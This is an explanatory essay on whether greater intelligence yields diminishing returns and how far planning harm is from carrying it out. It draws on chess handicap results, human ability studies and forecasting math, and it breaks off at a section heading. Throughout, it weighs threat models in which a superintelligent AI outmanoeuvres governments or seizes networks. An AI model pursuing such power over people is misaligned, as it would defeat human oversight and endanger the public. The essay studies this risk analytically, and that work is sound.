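# Whether Greater Intelligence Yields Diminishing Returns in Real Tasks, and the Gap Between Planning Harm and Carrying It Out

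## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the best human minds, and perhaps whole organisations, at nearly every mental task. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe assume that such a system could do almost anything its goals required, including designing weapons, seizing computer networks and outmanoeuvring governments. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Critics reply that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains in many real tasks, and that carrying out a harmful plan takes much more than devising one. Evidence on these two claims comes from chess, forecasting, weather prediction, chemistry, drug development, economics, terrorism and computer security.

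The reply about returns is that intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that each equal addition of intelligence improves the result by less than the one before. This alone is not reassuring, because a result that grows with the logarithm of its input has diminishing returns everywhere but no ceiling. The reply is reassuring only if results level off not far above the level of able humans in the tasks on which a catastrophe would depend.

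The reply about execution concerns the gap between making a plan, however good, and carrying it out. Either reply can be right while the other is wrong. A planner with no laboratory, money or staff could keep making better plans as its intelligence grew, with no diminishing returns in their quality, and still be unable to carry them out. A planner no better than a good human professional might gain little from extra intelligence, but if it worked entirely inside a computer network, where typing a command carries out the action, there would be hardly any gap between planning and doing.

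### Intelligence, speed, copies and resources

Testing either claim requires separating intelligence from the things that usually come with it. Intelligence is defined narrowly here as the ability to reach good conclusions and plans from given information. Greater speed lets a thinker reach the same conclusions sooner, and making a thousand copies of it produces more conclusions of the same quality. Money, machines and followers let a thinker act on its conclusions. Manual skill, such as a machinist's, is also separate from intelligence in this sense.

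Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, prefers a wider definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the future toward outcomes that an agent ranks highly. This suits his purposes, but it makes success part of the definition, and the critics dispute how much success intelligence brings. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, takes this kind of definition to its logical conclusion, that if intelligence is power, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

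Physical skill includes a good deal of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. In 2026, the economist Noah Smith gave the example on his blog Noahpinion of the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of those mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall. Smith says that even the people at Zeiss could not explain how they do it. The method consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, which is why rivals have not stolen it. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, spent four decades building up a similar stock of tricks.

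Smith's larger argument is that AI could transform the economy even if intelligence itself tops out. Firms can build more data centres and run more AI agents in parallel, which they can't do with human minds. Systems that take in data from sensors all over a factory could pick up and improve tacit knowledge through volume and speed. AI may also discover what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or pass on, as language models seem to have done with human speech. Running more agents and handling more data are matters of scale, as he says. He attributes the discovery of cloud laws to a computer's huge working memory, but a system that finds a pattern no person could find in the same data has reached a better conclusion from given information, which is intelligence in the narrow sense. If such laws are common, they are evidence against a ceiling near the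 human level.

Scale alone could still achieve a lot. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, with no improvement in the work itself.

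"Equal addition" is hard to define because intelligence has no agreed unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that no single linear scale captures it. Researchers therefore use stand-ins such as computing power or playing strength, which makes it easy to confuse two curves: how intelligence grows with computing power, and how results improve with intelligence. Yudkowsky separates the two when he discusses evolution, where the result is surviving offspring. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was by reputation among the cleverest people who ever lived and had one child.

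### Four reasons why returns might diminish

When the available information does not determine the answer, even the best possible predictor makes some mistakes. The error that no predictor could remove is called the irreducible error. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained humans are already close to this limit when they forecast political events. The clearest examples of the limit are chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson note in *The Power of Intelligence* that returns in these systems are logarithmic, because each halving of the initial error extends a reliable forecast by the same amount of time, so each extra day takes more work than the last.

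A second obstacle is that some problems require too much computation. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives the example of chess, where about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns produce some 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer will ever check them all, which rules out perfect play by brute force. But chess programs beat every human player while checking only a tiny fraction of the sequences, so there is plenty of room for better play without an exhaustive search.

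Or the thinker may lack a complement, an input such as experiments or machinery without which more thinking achieves little. In Yudkowsky's example, a meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, while the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Suppose a magical factory now makes the buns without any work. Ten hot dogs require 55 units, so 54 units are still not enough for a tenth meal. Economists use more general models of the same kind for production with AI, with computing or physical work in place of the hot dogs.

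The payoff from greater intelligence may also be bounded. Even a genius can do no better than draw against a careful tic-tac-toe player. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that an animal that already outwits the average deer gains nothing in hunting from a larger brain.

These obstacles differ in what could overcome them. Better algorithms and more hardware make a demanding calculation more feasible, and money and time can often supply a missing complement, but a perfect score can't be improved. Missing information is an intermediate case, since a new instrument can make error that looked irreducible reducible, but cleverer analysis of the old data can't.

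### How close humans are to the ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues that intelligence has a ceiling and that humans are not far below it. He starts from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience and prior knowledge. Intelligence in this sense is a ratio with a maximum value, because no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. In posts from March 2026, quoted by Smith, Chollet compared gains in intelligence to "making the ball rounder" as opposed to making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing makes little difference. He grants that clever humans fall somewhat short of the optimum and that machines will think faster and remember more, but says people mostly get those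 advantages too, through their tools.

An optimum does seem to exist for any fixed task and body of experience, but the posts give no measurement of how close humans are to it. A learner at the optimum would still gain skill from more experience, so a bound on the ratio doesn't limit what the learner can eventually do. Smith also objects to the point about tools, arguing that groups of people have to compress what they know into words before they can share it, while a computer can work on the whole pattern at once.

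Heylighen argues that the nature of a task limits how much greater intelligence can help. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess, where the rules are fixed and a solver can check the answer. But most decisions that matter to people concern societies, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where chance, missing data and constant novelty keep the future uncertain. Further reasoning in these fields brings diminishing returns because there is "no unlimited supply of reliable information". In his example, statistics show roughly where and when crime happens, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, since nobody has the data on people's passing moods and circumstances. A system that only improved its own software would still lack such information and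 would have to take measurements in the world to get it.

This is a good reason to expect the returns to differ widely from task to task. It is weaker evidence that humans have reached the limit in the open-ended ones, because a field can contain both much irreducible error and much avoidable error. The two kinds of problem also overlap in practice. Designing a drug depends partly on calculation and partly on how a patient's body responds, and a thinker who excels at the calculation may change how much of the rest needs trial and error.

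Yudkowsky argues from the fossil record that humans are unlikely to be near any ceiling. If each further step in intelligence had been ten times as hard for evolution as the last, the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus*, a much earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Brain size supports the same conclusion. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when a mutation made it more efficient, a species that was already clever enough would have benefited most from a smaller brain that used less energy. Human ancestors instead evolved brains about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

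Yudkowsky adds that the human mind looks makeshift. People program computers with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers do not share. MIRI's *The Problem* mentions the birth canal, which could widen only so far before it interfered with walking upright, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. According to Yudkowsky, nobody has found a reason why building minds should suddenly become much harder just past the human level.

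In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares return to the fact that humans landed on the moon and chimpanzees did not. They concede that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus and that more intelligence may not always bring more power, but they deny that the limits happen to lie close to the human range. They point out that animal intelligence is complicated too, yet a qualitative gap still opened between apes and humans.

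Yudkowsky himself raises the most serious objection to this comparison, which is that no single human brain reached the moon. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and they talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates over centuries. If most of the gain came from crossing that threshold once, a more intelligent brain might not bring a second gain of the same size. *Limits to Learning* raises a similar doubt, drawing on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which is about how much human ability depends on culture. Yudkowsky replies that every invention is a one-time gain, that inventions keep coming, and that a species this young has probably not crossed every important threshold. Machines might, for example, transfer complete skills to one another, whereas people can only describe theirs.

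The reply is fair, though some of the headroom Yudkowsky points to, such as room to expand onto new hardware or to run a billion steps in sequence, comes from resources and speed rather than intelligence. The fossil evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it covers evolution up to the human level and measures success in offspring. Yudkowsky allows that the returns may have levelled off in very recent evolution, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Still, his arguments together make it unlikely that minds in general stop improving at the human level, but they don't establish much about any particular task. Heninger and Johnson hold, without contradiction, that many tasks leave ample room above human performance and that some have a provably low ceiling. Genewein and colleagues take rapid progress far past the human level seriously, and they also say that superintelligence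 would not be omnipotent.

### From a plan to its execution

Simple arithmetic illustrates the claim about execution. If a plan has five necessary, independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3%. With three independent tries at each step, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. Each step then succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 0.875^5 of the time, or about 51%. To do as well with only one try at each step, a planner would need enough foresight to raise every step's chance of success from 50% to 87.5%, so patience and enough supplies for repeated tries can substitute for a great deal of cleverness.

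However, gains in foresight compound over the steps of a plan. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a plan of six or seven steps has about an even chance of succeeding. At 99% per step, a plan of 69 steps has the same chance. The improvement in each step is modest and leaves little left to gain, but it lets the planner attempt plans about ten times as long.

A retry is worth more with feedback, because learning why one attempt failed improves the odds of the next. Feedback can also replace prediction. One reader replied to Heninger and Johnson that people cope with weather they can't predict by preparing to handle whatever comes, and that skilled pinball players keep the ball where they can control the next shot. MIRI similarly says that success in long projects takes skill at adapting to obstacles and the persistence to carry on. Yudkowsky also gives retries great weight in the problem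 of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to solve given a hundred years and "unlimited retries".

Real steps are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose half of all groups that attempt a five-step plan are competent, with a 95% chance at each step, and half are hopeless, with a 5% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the plan succeeds about 39% of the time on single tries, because a group that succeeds at one step is likely to succeed at the next. Allowing three tries at each step raises the figure only to 50%, because the hopeless groups keep failing for the same reason, often a missing piece of tacit knowledge, and the competent ones seldom need the extra tries. Failure can also end the project through an arrest, an accident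 or a lack of money. If each failed try carries a one-in-five chance of doing so, the 51% chance of success for independent steps with three tries each falls to 29%.

| Five necessary steps | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One try at 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Three independent tries at 50% | 87.5% | 51% |
| Three tries, improving with feedback from 50% to 70% to 90% | 98.5% | 93% |
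| Three tries at 50%, each failure with a 20% risk of ending the project | 78% | 29% |
| Half the groups competent, half hopeless; one try | 50% on average | 39% |
| Half the groups competent, half hopeless; three tries | 57% on average | 50% |

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step also assumes a single route. A capable planner looks for a plan with fewer steps or keeps a second route open in case the first closes. Heylighen lists many things that could upset an ambitious scheme, including rust, termites, blackouts and software bugs, and concludes that no agent could remove every possible obstacle. That is true, but an attacker only needs to get past the obstacles on one route. Both attackers and defenders can learn from a failed attempt, and defenders may close that route before the next one.

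## Chess: how much material superior play can make up for

Chess is a good place to measure what extra skill buys, because players have a common scale of strength and computers are far past the best humans on it. On the Elo scale, a lead of *d* points predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 99%.

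| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Gain from the last 200 points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 26 percentage points | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 15 | 10 to 1 |
| 600 | 97% | 6 | 32 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 | 100 to 1 |

Each 200-point gain in Elo multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 3.2, but successive gains add less and less to the player's expected score. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains why in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper about AI systems that help to build their successors. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests in which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Some papers measure chess programs in Elo and so report that they have improved only linearly. Measured by the odds of beating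 a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord says that there is often little discussion of which measure is the natural one, or whether one exists.

The useful measure depends on what the player needs. The difference between 97% and 99% hardly matters in a single game. But for a player who has to win fifty games in a row, the gain compounds, as it does over the steps of a plan, and the chance of success rises from about 22% to about 61% if there are no draws. The essayist Gwern Branwen emphasizes small advantages that compound like this. So saying that intelligence has diminishing returns means little without specifying which result is supposed to level off.

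In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the psychologist Tom Stafford gives the highest human rating ever as Magnus Carlsen's 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. By the Elo formula, a program rated 3600 should score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. This is a rough estimate because programs earn their ratings mostly against one another. Ordinary games against humans are no longer a useful measure of improvement, since even a program 500 points stronger could gain at most two percentage points. Measuring the value of the extra skill requires making the program's task harder.

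### Starting without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap chess, or odds chess, sets skill against resources by having the stronger side start with a piece missing. Most of the recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a search through continuations. Its developers run versions for handicap games on the website Lichess. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman hosts them on his home computers and reports many of the scores. He estimates that if a missing pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a missing knight counts as about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8.

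The table gives the main results. "3 min + 2 s" means the human has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Blitz allows a few minutes, bullet one minute, and classical an hour or more.

| Missing piece | Opponent | Human's time | Games | Program's wins, draws, losses | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmasters, three matches (against Komodo Dragon) | 15 min + 10 s | 21 | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
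| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mixed, fast | 10 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mixed, fast | 14 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 8 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
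| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | Club event in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen | Players with bullet ratings over 3000 on Lichess | 1 min | 446 | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

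Before 2024, grandmasters given an extra knight could expect to beat a chess program. According to Marcogio9 (2024), *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Komodo Dragon had the best result of any program at 15 minutes, and it still lost overall across three matches. By 2025, the best players in the world were losing badly in blitz even with the extra knight. Kaufman reported in a forum exchange with Uri Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that Caruana lost by 8½ to ½ when he was number two in the world. Kaufman (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura scored 12.5%, about three times the 4% that other top-50 players had scored in 80 games without a win. Nakamura had planned to play only three games but continued in the hope of a second win, which he didn't get. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that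 he also lost a match with an extra rook, despite having the first move in eight of the fourteen games. He had expected the rook to make a bigger difference. He drew a bullet match against the version that plays without a queen.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports the most recent results, which come from a public challenge. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore a version of the program that started without its queen while the human started without a knight. The program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed entrants an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with 20 points to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 25 to 32, and nobody else scored much above 30%. Wins against the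 program took more than 70 moves on average. On 21 March 2026, Kaufman opened a new challenge in which the program starts without either knight, at three minutes with no added time.

These are mostly casual games that strong players chose to play online, sometimes while talking to an audience, and the man who reports them also runs the program. But the games are public, and the Jerusalem event was stricter. Its players competed for prize money at a club, under conditions that ruled out cheating.

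### How much a human gains from time

The Jerusalem event also allows the best comparison of fast and slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players had 90 minutes each, while the program moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. In the games it started without a rook, it scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That corresponds to a rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. In blitz with the same handicap, its results against top-50 grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2909. The gap is about 600 points, compared with the roughly 500 that Kaufman gives as the usual difference between blitz and classical play.

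The Jerusalem figure rests on 31 games, so chance alone could move it by a hundred points either way. Many of the players were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings, which would make the program's result more impressive. Even so, thinking time has a large effect. Kaufman now estimates that in classical games the program would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. In fast games, players a couple of hundred points above 2600 lose badly to it even when it starts without a knight.

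In Jerusalem, everyone who won a rook game had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with those of a top program. Some of the losers reached 90 to 92%. The winners simplified the position by trading pieces until the extra rook decided the game. The losers usually went wrong in long tactical complications that they might have solved with more time.

This suggests that superior play makes up for missing material entirely through the opponent's mistakes, since no amount of skill could beat a perfect opponent when starting without a rook. The program avoids exchanges and keeps the position difficult until the human has made enough mistakes. Humans make fewer mistakes when they have more time or the position is simpler. Part of the program's advantage is speed rather than intelligence in the narrow sense. Even in the slow games against Benjamin, it examined 20,000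 positions per move in about a second. After three games the developers raised the limit to 30,000, and the program won one and drew four of the remaining five, although Kaufman says this may be a coincidence.

### Learning to play against people

A program that is much stronger than any human at normal chess is not necessarily good at handicap chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that when a player is missing a piece, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than finding the best move, even if this means giving up another pawn or two. The developers of the chess program Leela first gave it a setting called contempt, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker, and then retrained its neural network on knight-handicap games against a program that imitated strong human play.

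Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares the matches before and after this retraining. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but in the games at three minutes plus two seconds, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against the older version and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the retrained one. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 430 points. Sixteen games are too few to measure the improvement exactly, but it was clearly large, and it came from learning how people play.

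Ameya Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) found that searching more positions can eventually lower a chess program's win rate when it plays without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, the program won 23% of the time when it searched 100 positions per move and 35% when it searched 800, but only 25% when it searched 20,000. As an ordinary search explores more positions, it finds better replies for the opponent. With a queen missing, the best replies refute everything the program might try, so the search becomes a poor guide to what would trouble a real opponent.

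Joshi's remedy was to let the program search deeply for its own moves but only briefly for the opponent's. After examining one of the opponent's decisions a set number of times, the program stops revising its estimate of how likely each reply is. The win rates at the three search sizes became 37%, 58% and 82%. If these are treated as expected scores, each doubling of the search adds between 44 and 50 Elo points over the whole range, so each extra thousand positions adds less as the search grows. In online games against humans, the method added about 150 points.

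More calculation was useless or harmful until the program had a realistic model of its opponents, which supports the view that more thinking helps only in combination with other resources. But the missing resource was knowledge, and the developers supplied it within about a year without reducing the handicap. They had unusually good conditions for this, because Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025 and losing a game had no serious consequences.

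*When do brains beat brawn in chess* is an amateur's account of playing against a handicapped Stockfish. The amateur, rated about 1100, needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. This was the ordinary Stockfish program, which had no training for handicap games and didn't learn from one game to the next as the amateur did.

### From the board to the world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that success at chess is a poor guide to power in the world. They class winning a chess game as a short-term goal, like designing a bridge or writing a program, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Running a company or a country for a decade is different, since nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. Like Heylighen, they think that chance and other people's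 decisions limit foresight in such matters. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence doesn't help. Plans that branch through many moves and countermoves should therefore be much less useful in the world than on a chessboard.

They also think the usual comparison is wrong, because a powerful AI with long-term plans would face humans equipped with AI tools for short-term work, such as writing secure software. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage.

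The distinction between kinds of work is sensible, and the odds games partly support it, since Leela wins without foreseeing the whole game. But this also weakens the conclusion, because Leela still wins lost positions by creating problems that people solve badly. If an AI system could do the same to a company's managers or a country's officials, the unpredictability of the next decade would not protect them. It is uncertain whether one could, since real opponents can call in help, change the rules or refuse to play.

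Chess also fits poorly with the idea that humans with tools would keep up. As Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but such tournaments have died out, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman would answer that chess is a short-term task. A reader of their essay raises a different objection, that an AI system needs only one domain where deep strategy gives it an advantage, so they would have to show that no such domain exists.

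They also argue from the theory of computing. Once a machine passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can in principle compute anything that any other machine can. After that, they argue, its total resources matter more than the sophistication of its parts. In their view, humans passed a similar threshold with language, and Newton surpassed Archimedes mainly because he lived later and could build on more previous work. But the theorem is only about what a machine can compute given enough time. A person with pencil and paper could in principle do all of Leela's calculations, but those for the first move alone would take more than a lifetime.

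The essay's doubts about training have held up less well. It says that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, has had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. Ord credits the technique with much of AI's recent progress on tasks where a computer can check the answers. He adds that progress may stall where no such check exists, which is close to what Barak and Edelman say about long-term strategy.

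### Ability and success among people

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human life is a set of test scores for Swedish men, from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. For decades, Sweden's army tested nearly all young men. On average, doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, economists 1.0, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

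No group could have averaged that much on this test, because its nine-point scale has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts a perfect 9 only two standard deviations above the mean. Still, the large-company executives averaged only 6.7. The table also shows that scores rise with company size, which the essay leaves out. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and those with 25 to 249 employees averaged 0.6. If larger companies demand longer-range decisions, this is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

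Leaders' average intelligence can be modest even if the returns to intelligence don't diminish. Suppose suitability for the top jobs is a weighted sum of intelligence and many other traits, such as energy, charm and connections, and has a correlation of 0.25 with intelligence. If companies pick the best one in a thousand, those chosen will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.25 × 3.4, or about 0.84, in intelligence. That almost exactly matches the average for the Swedish executives. Yet in this model every extra standard deviation of intelligence adds the same amount to suitability, so returns don't diminish.

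Intelligence has limits in the model too. A candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would be 2.5 above the mean in suitability, below the cut-off of 3.1 for the top one in a thousand. Barak and Edelman reason that companies pay their executives so much that they would already have hired more intelligent ones if it helped. Their argument may well be right, but companies would behave the same way if intelligence had constant returns and a small weight.

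A larger study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), matched the Swedish army's test scores to the later earnings of 59,000 men. Ability rose strongly with pay over most of the range but levelled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University's summary (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

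*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) tried to repeat the result with very similar army data from Finland and found no plateau. The two countries look alike up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, average ability in Finland rises faster with earnings than it does lower down, and 29% of men in the top percentile of earners had the highest possible test score. Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the work to more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway and found that the top earners scored a standard deviation above the median earner. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported the plateau in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) and the later finding in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

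Earnings could keep rising with ability even if the plateau is real. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each level of pay, but the returns to ability depend on the average pay of people at each level of ability. If the very largest incomes are mostly luck, the top 1% of earners may be no more able on average than the next group down, while cleverer men could still earn more on average at every level of ability. Terviö also measured earnings by ability, and found that average earnings in Finland rose with test scores across the whole range. When he measured earnings by rank, the relation was almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and slightly steeper at the top. The steepening was more pronounced in euros, so here too the shape of the curve depends on the scale.

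In 2021, the psychologists Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold beyond which more ability stops helping or starts to hurt. They used four long-running studies that followed about 48,000 people in the United States and Britain from youth, and compared test scores with later education, work, health and social life. Where ability made a difference, the relation was nearly linear, and they found no threshold. But many of the relations were weak, so ability left most of the variation between people unexplained.

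All these results depend on which outcome is measured. Doctors score higher than chief executives but earn a third as much, so pay is a poor measure of what their intelligence achieves. The relationship between test scores and inventing also differs from the one between scores and pay in Sweden. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the top score in visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. These studies provide little evidence about minds beyond the human range. The top band of the nine-point army scale groups together about one man in 25, and a trend that is linear in human data may change anywhere beyond the highest scorer. The records of human chess players, up to Carlsen's rating of 2882, could not have shown whether a stronger player could give Caruana a knight and win.

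## Forecasting world events: AI against the best human forecasters

Chess players can see the whole position, but the facts available before an election or war may not settle the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor chose geopolitical forecasting to test their view that people are often already close to the irreducible error. The view comes from a 2025 essay that treats AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises it. They accept that AI can far outperform people in a few tasks where human limitations are severe, such as chess. But they predict that it will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the prediction in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.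 He generally disagrees with the two, but says he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction.

The obvious people to compare AI against are superforecasters, whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found them. Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and reported in 2005 that the experts had barely beaten random guessing. By 2015 he had identified a group of people with real forecasting skill, so at least some of the experts' error had been avoidable rather than due to political events being unpredictable.

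### The part of the error that nobody can remove

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always right scores 0.

Suppose that an event has a true probability *p* and that the forecast is *f*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is

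p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which remains even if the forecast is perfect, and (p − f)² is the error that a better forecast would remove. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on average, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22, and a perfect forecast scores 0.21, which is the irreducible error. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the average score by three times as much as moving from 0.6 to 0.7.

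However, the true probability depends on what the forecaster could know. Suppose that half the events that look 70% likely are really 90% likely and the other half are 50% likely. A forecaster who can tell them apart scores 0.17 on average, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25, which beats the supposedly perfect 0.21. If telling them apart takes a new fact, such as an opinion poll, then intelligence alone isn't enough. But the clue may be in data that everyone already has, and a better analyst could use it.

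Nobody can observe *p*, only whether the event happened, so scores alone don't show how much of the error was avoidable. The best score anyone has achieved on a set of questions is an upper limit on the irreducible error, apart from the effect of luck.

### What a small edge is worth

An improvement from 0.22 to 0.21 looks trivial, but it can be worth a lot to someone who uses it again and again. Suppose a prediction market, where people bet on events by trading contracts, sells for 60 cents a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor who knows that p = 0.7 makes money grow fastest in the long run by staking a quarter of it on each such bet. A win then multiplies the money by 7/6 and a loss by 3/4, so the average growth rate per bet is

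0.7 × ln(7/6) + 0.3 × ln(3/4) ≈ 0.0216

Without fees, doubling the money takes about 32 bets (ln 2 / 0.0216). The table compares three bettors with different forecasts, each staking the best amount for their forecast against the 60-cent price.

| Bettor's forecast | Expected Brier score | Average growth per bet | Money after 320 bets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2200 | 0 | unchanged |
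| 65% | 0.2125 | 1.6% | 166 times the start |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 2.2% | 1,000 times the start |

Going from 65% to 70% lowers the Brier score by only 0.0025 but makes the final sum six times as large. Because growth compounds, the final sum doesn't level off even though the growth rate and the score do. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that scores are flattening, the payoff from forecasting doesn't have to flatten too.

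Because of luck, even the bettor who knows the true probability has roughly a one-in-four chance of being behind after 32 bets. The example assumes that somebody keeps selling at 60 cents.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

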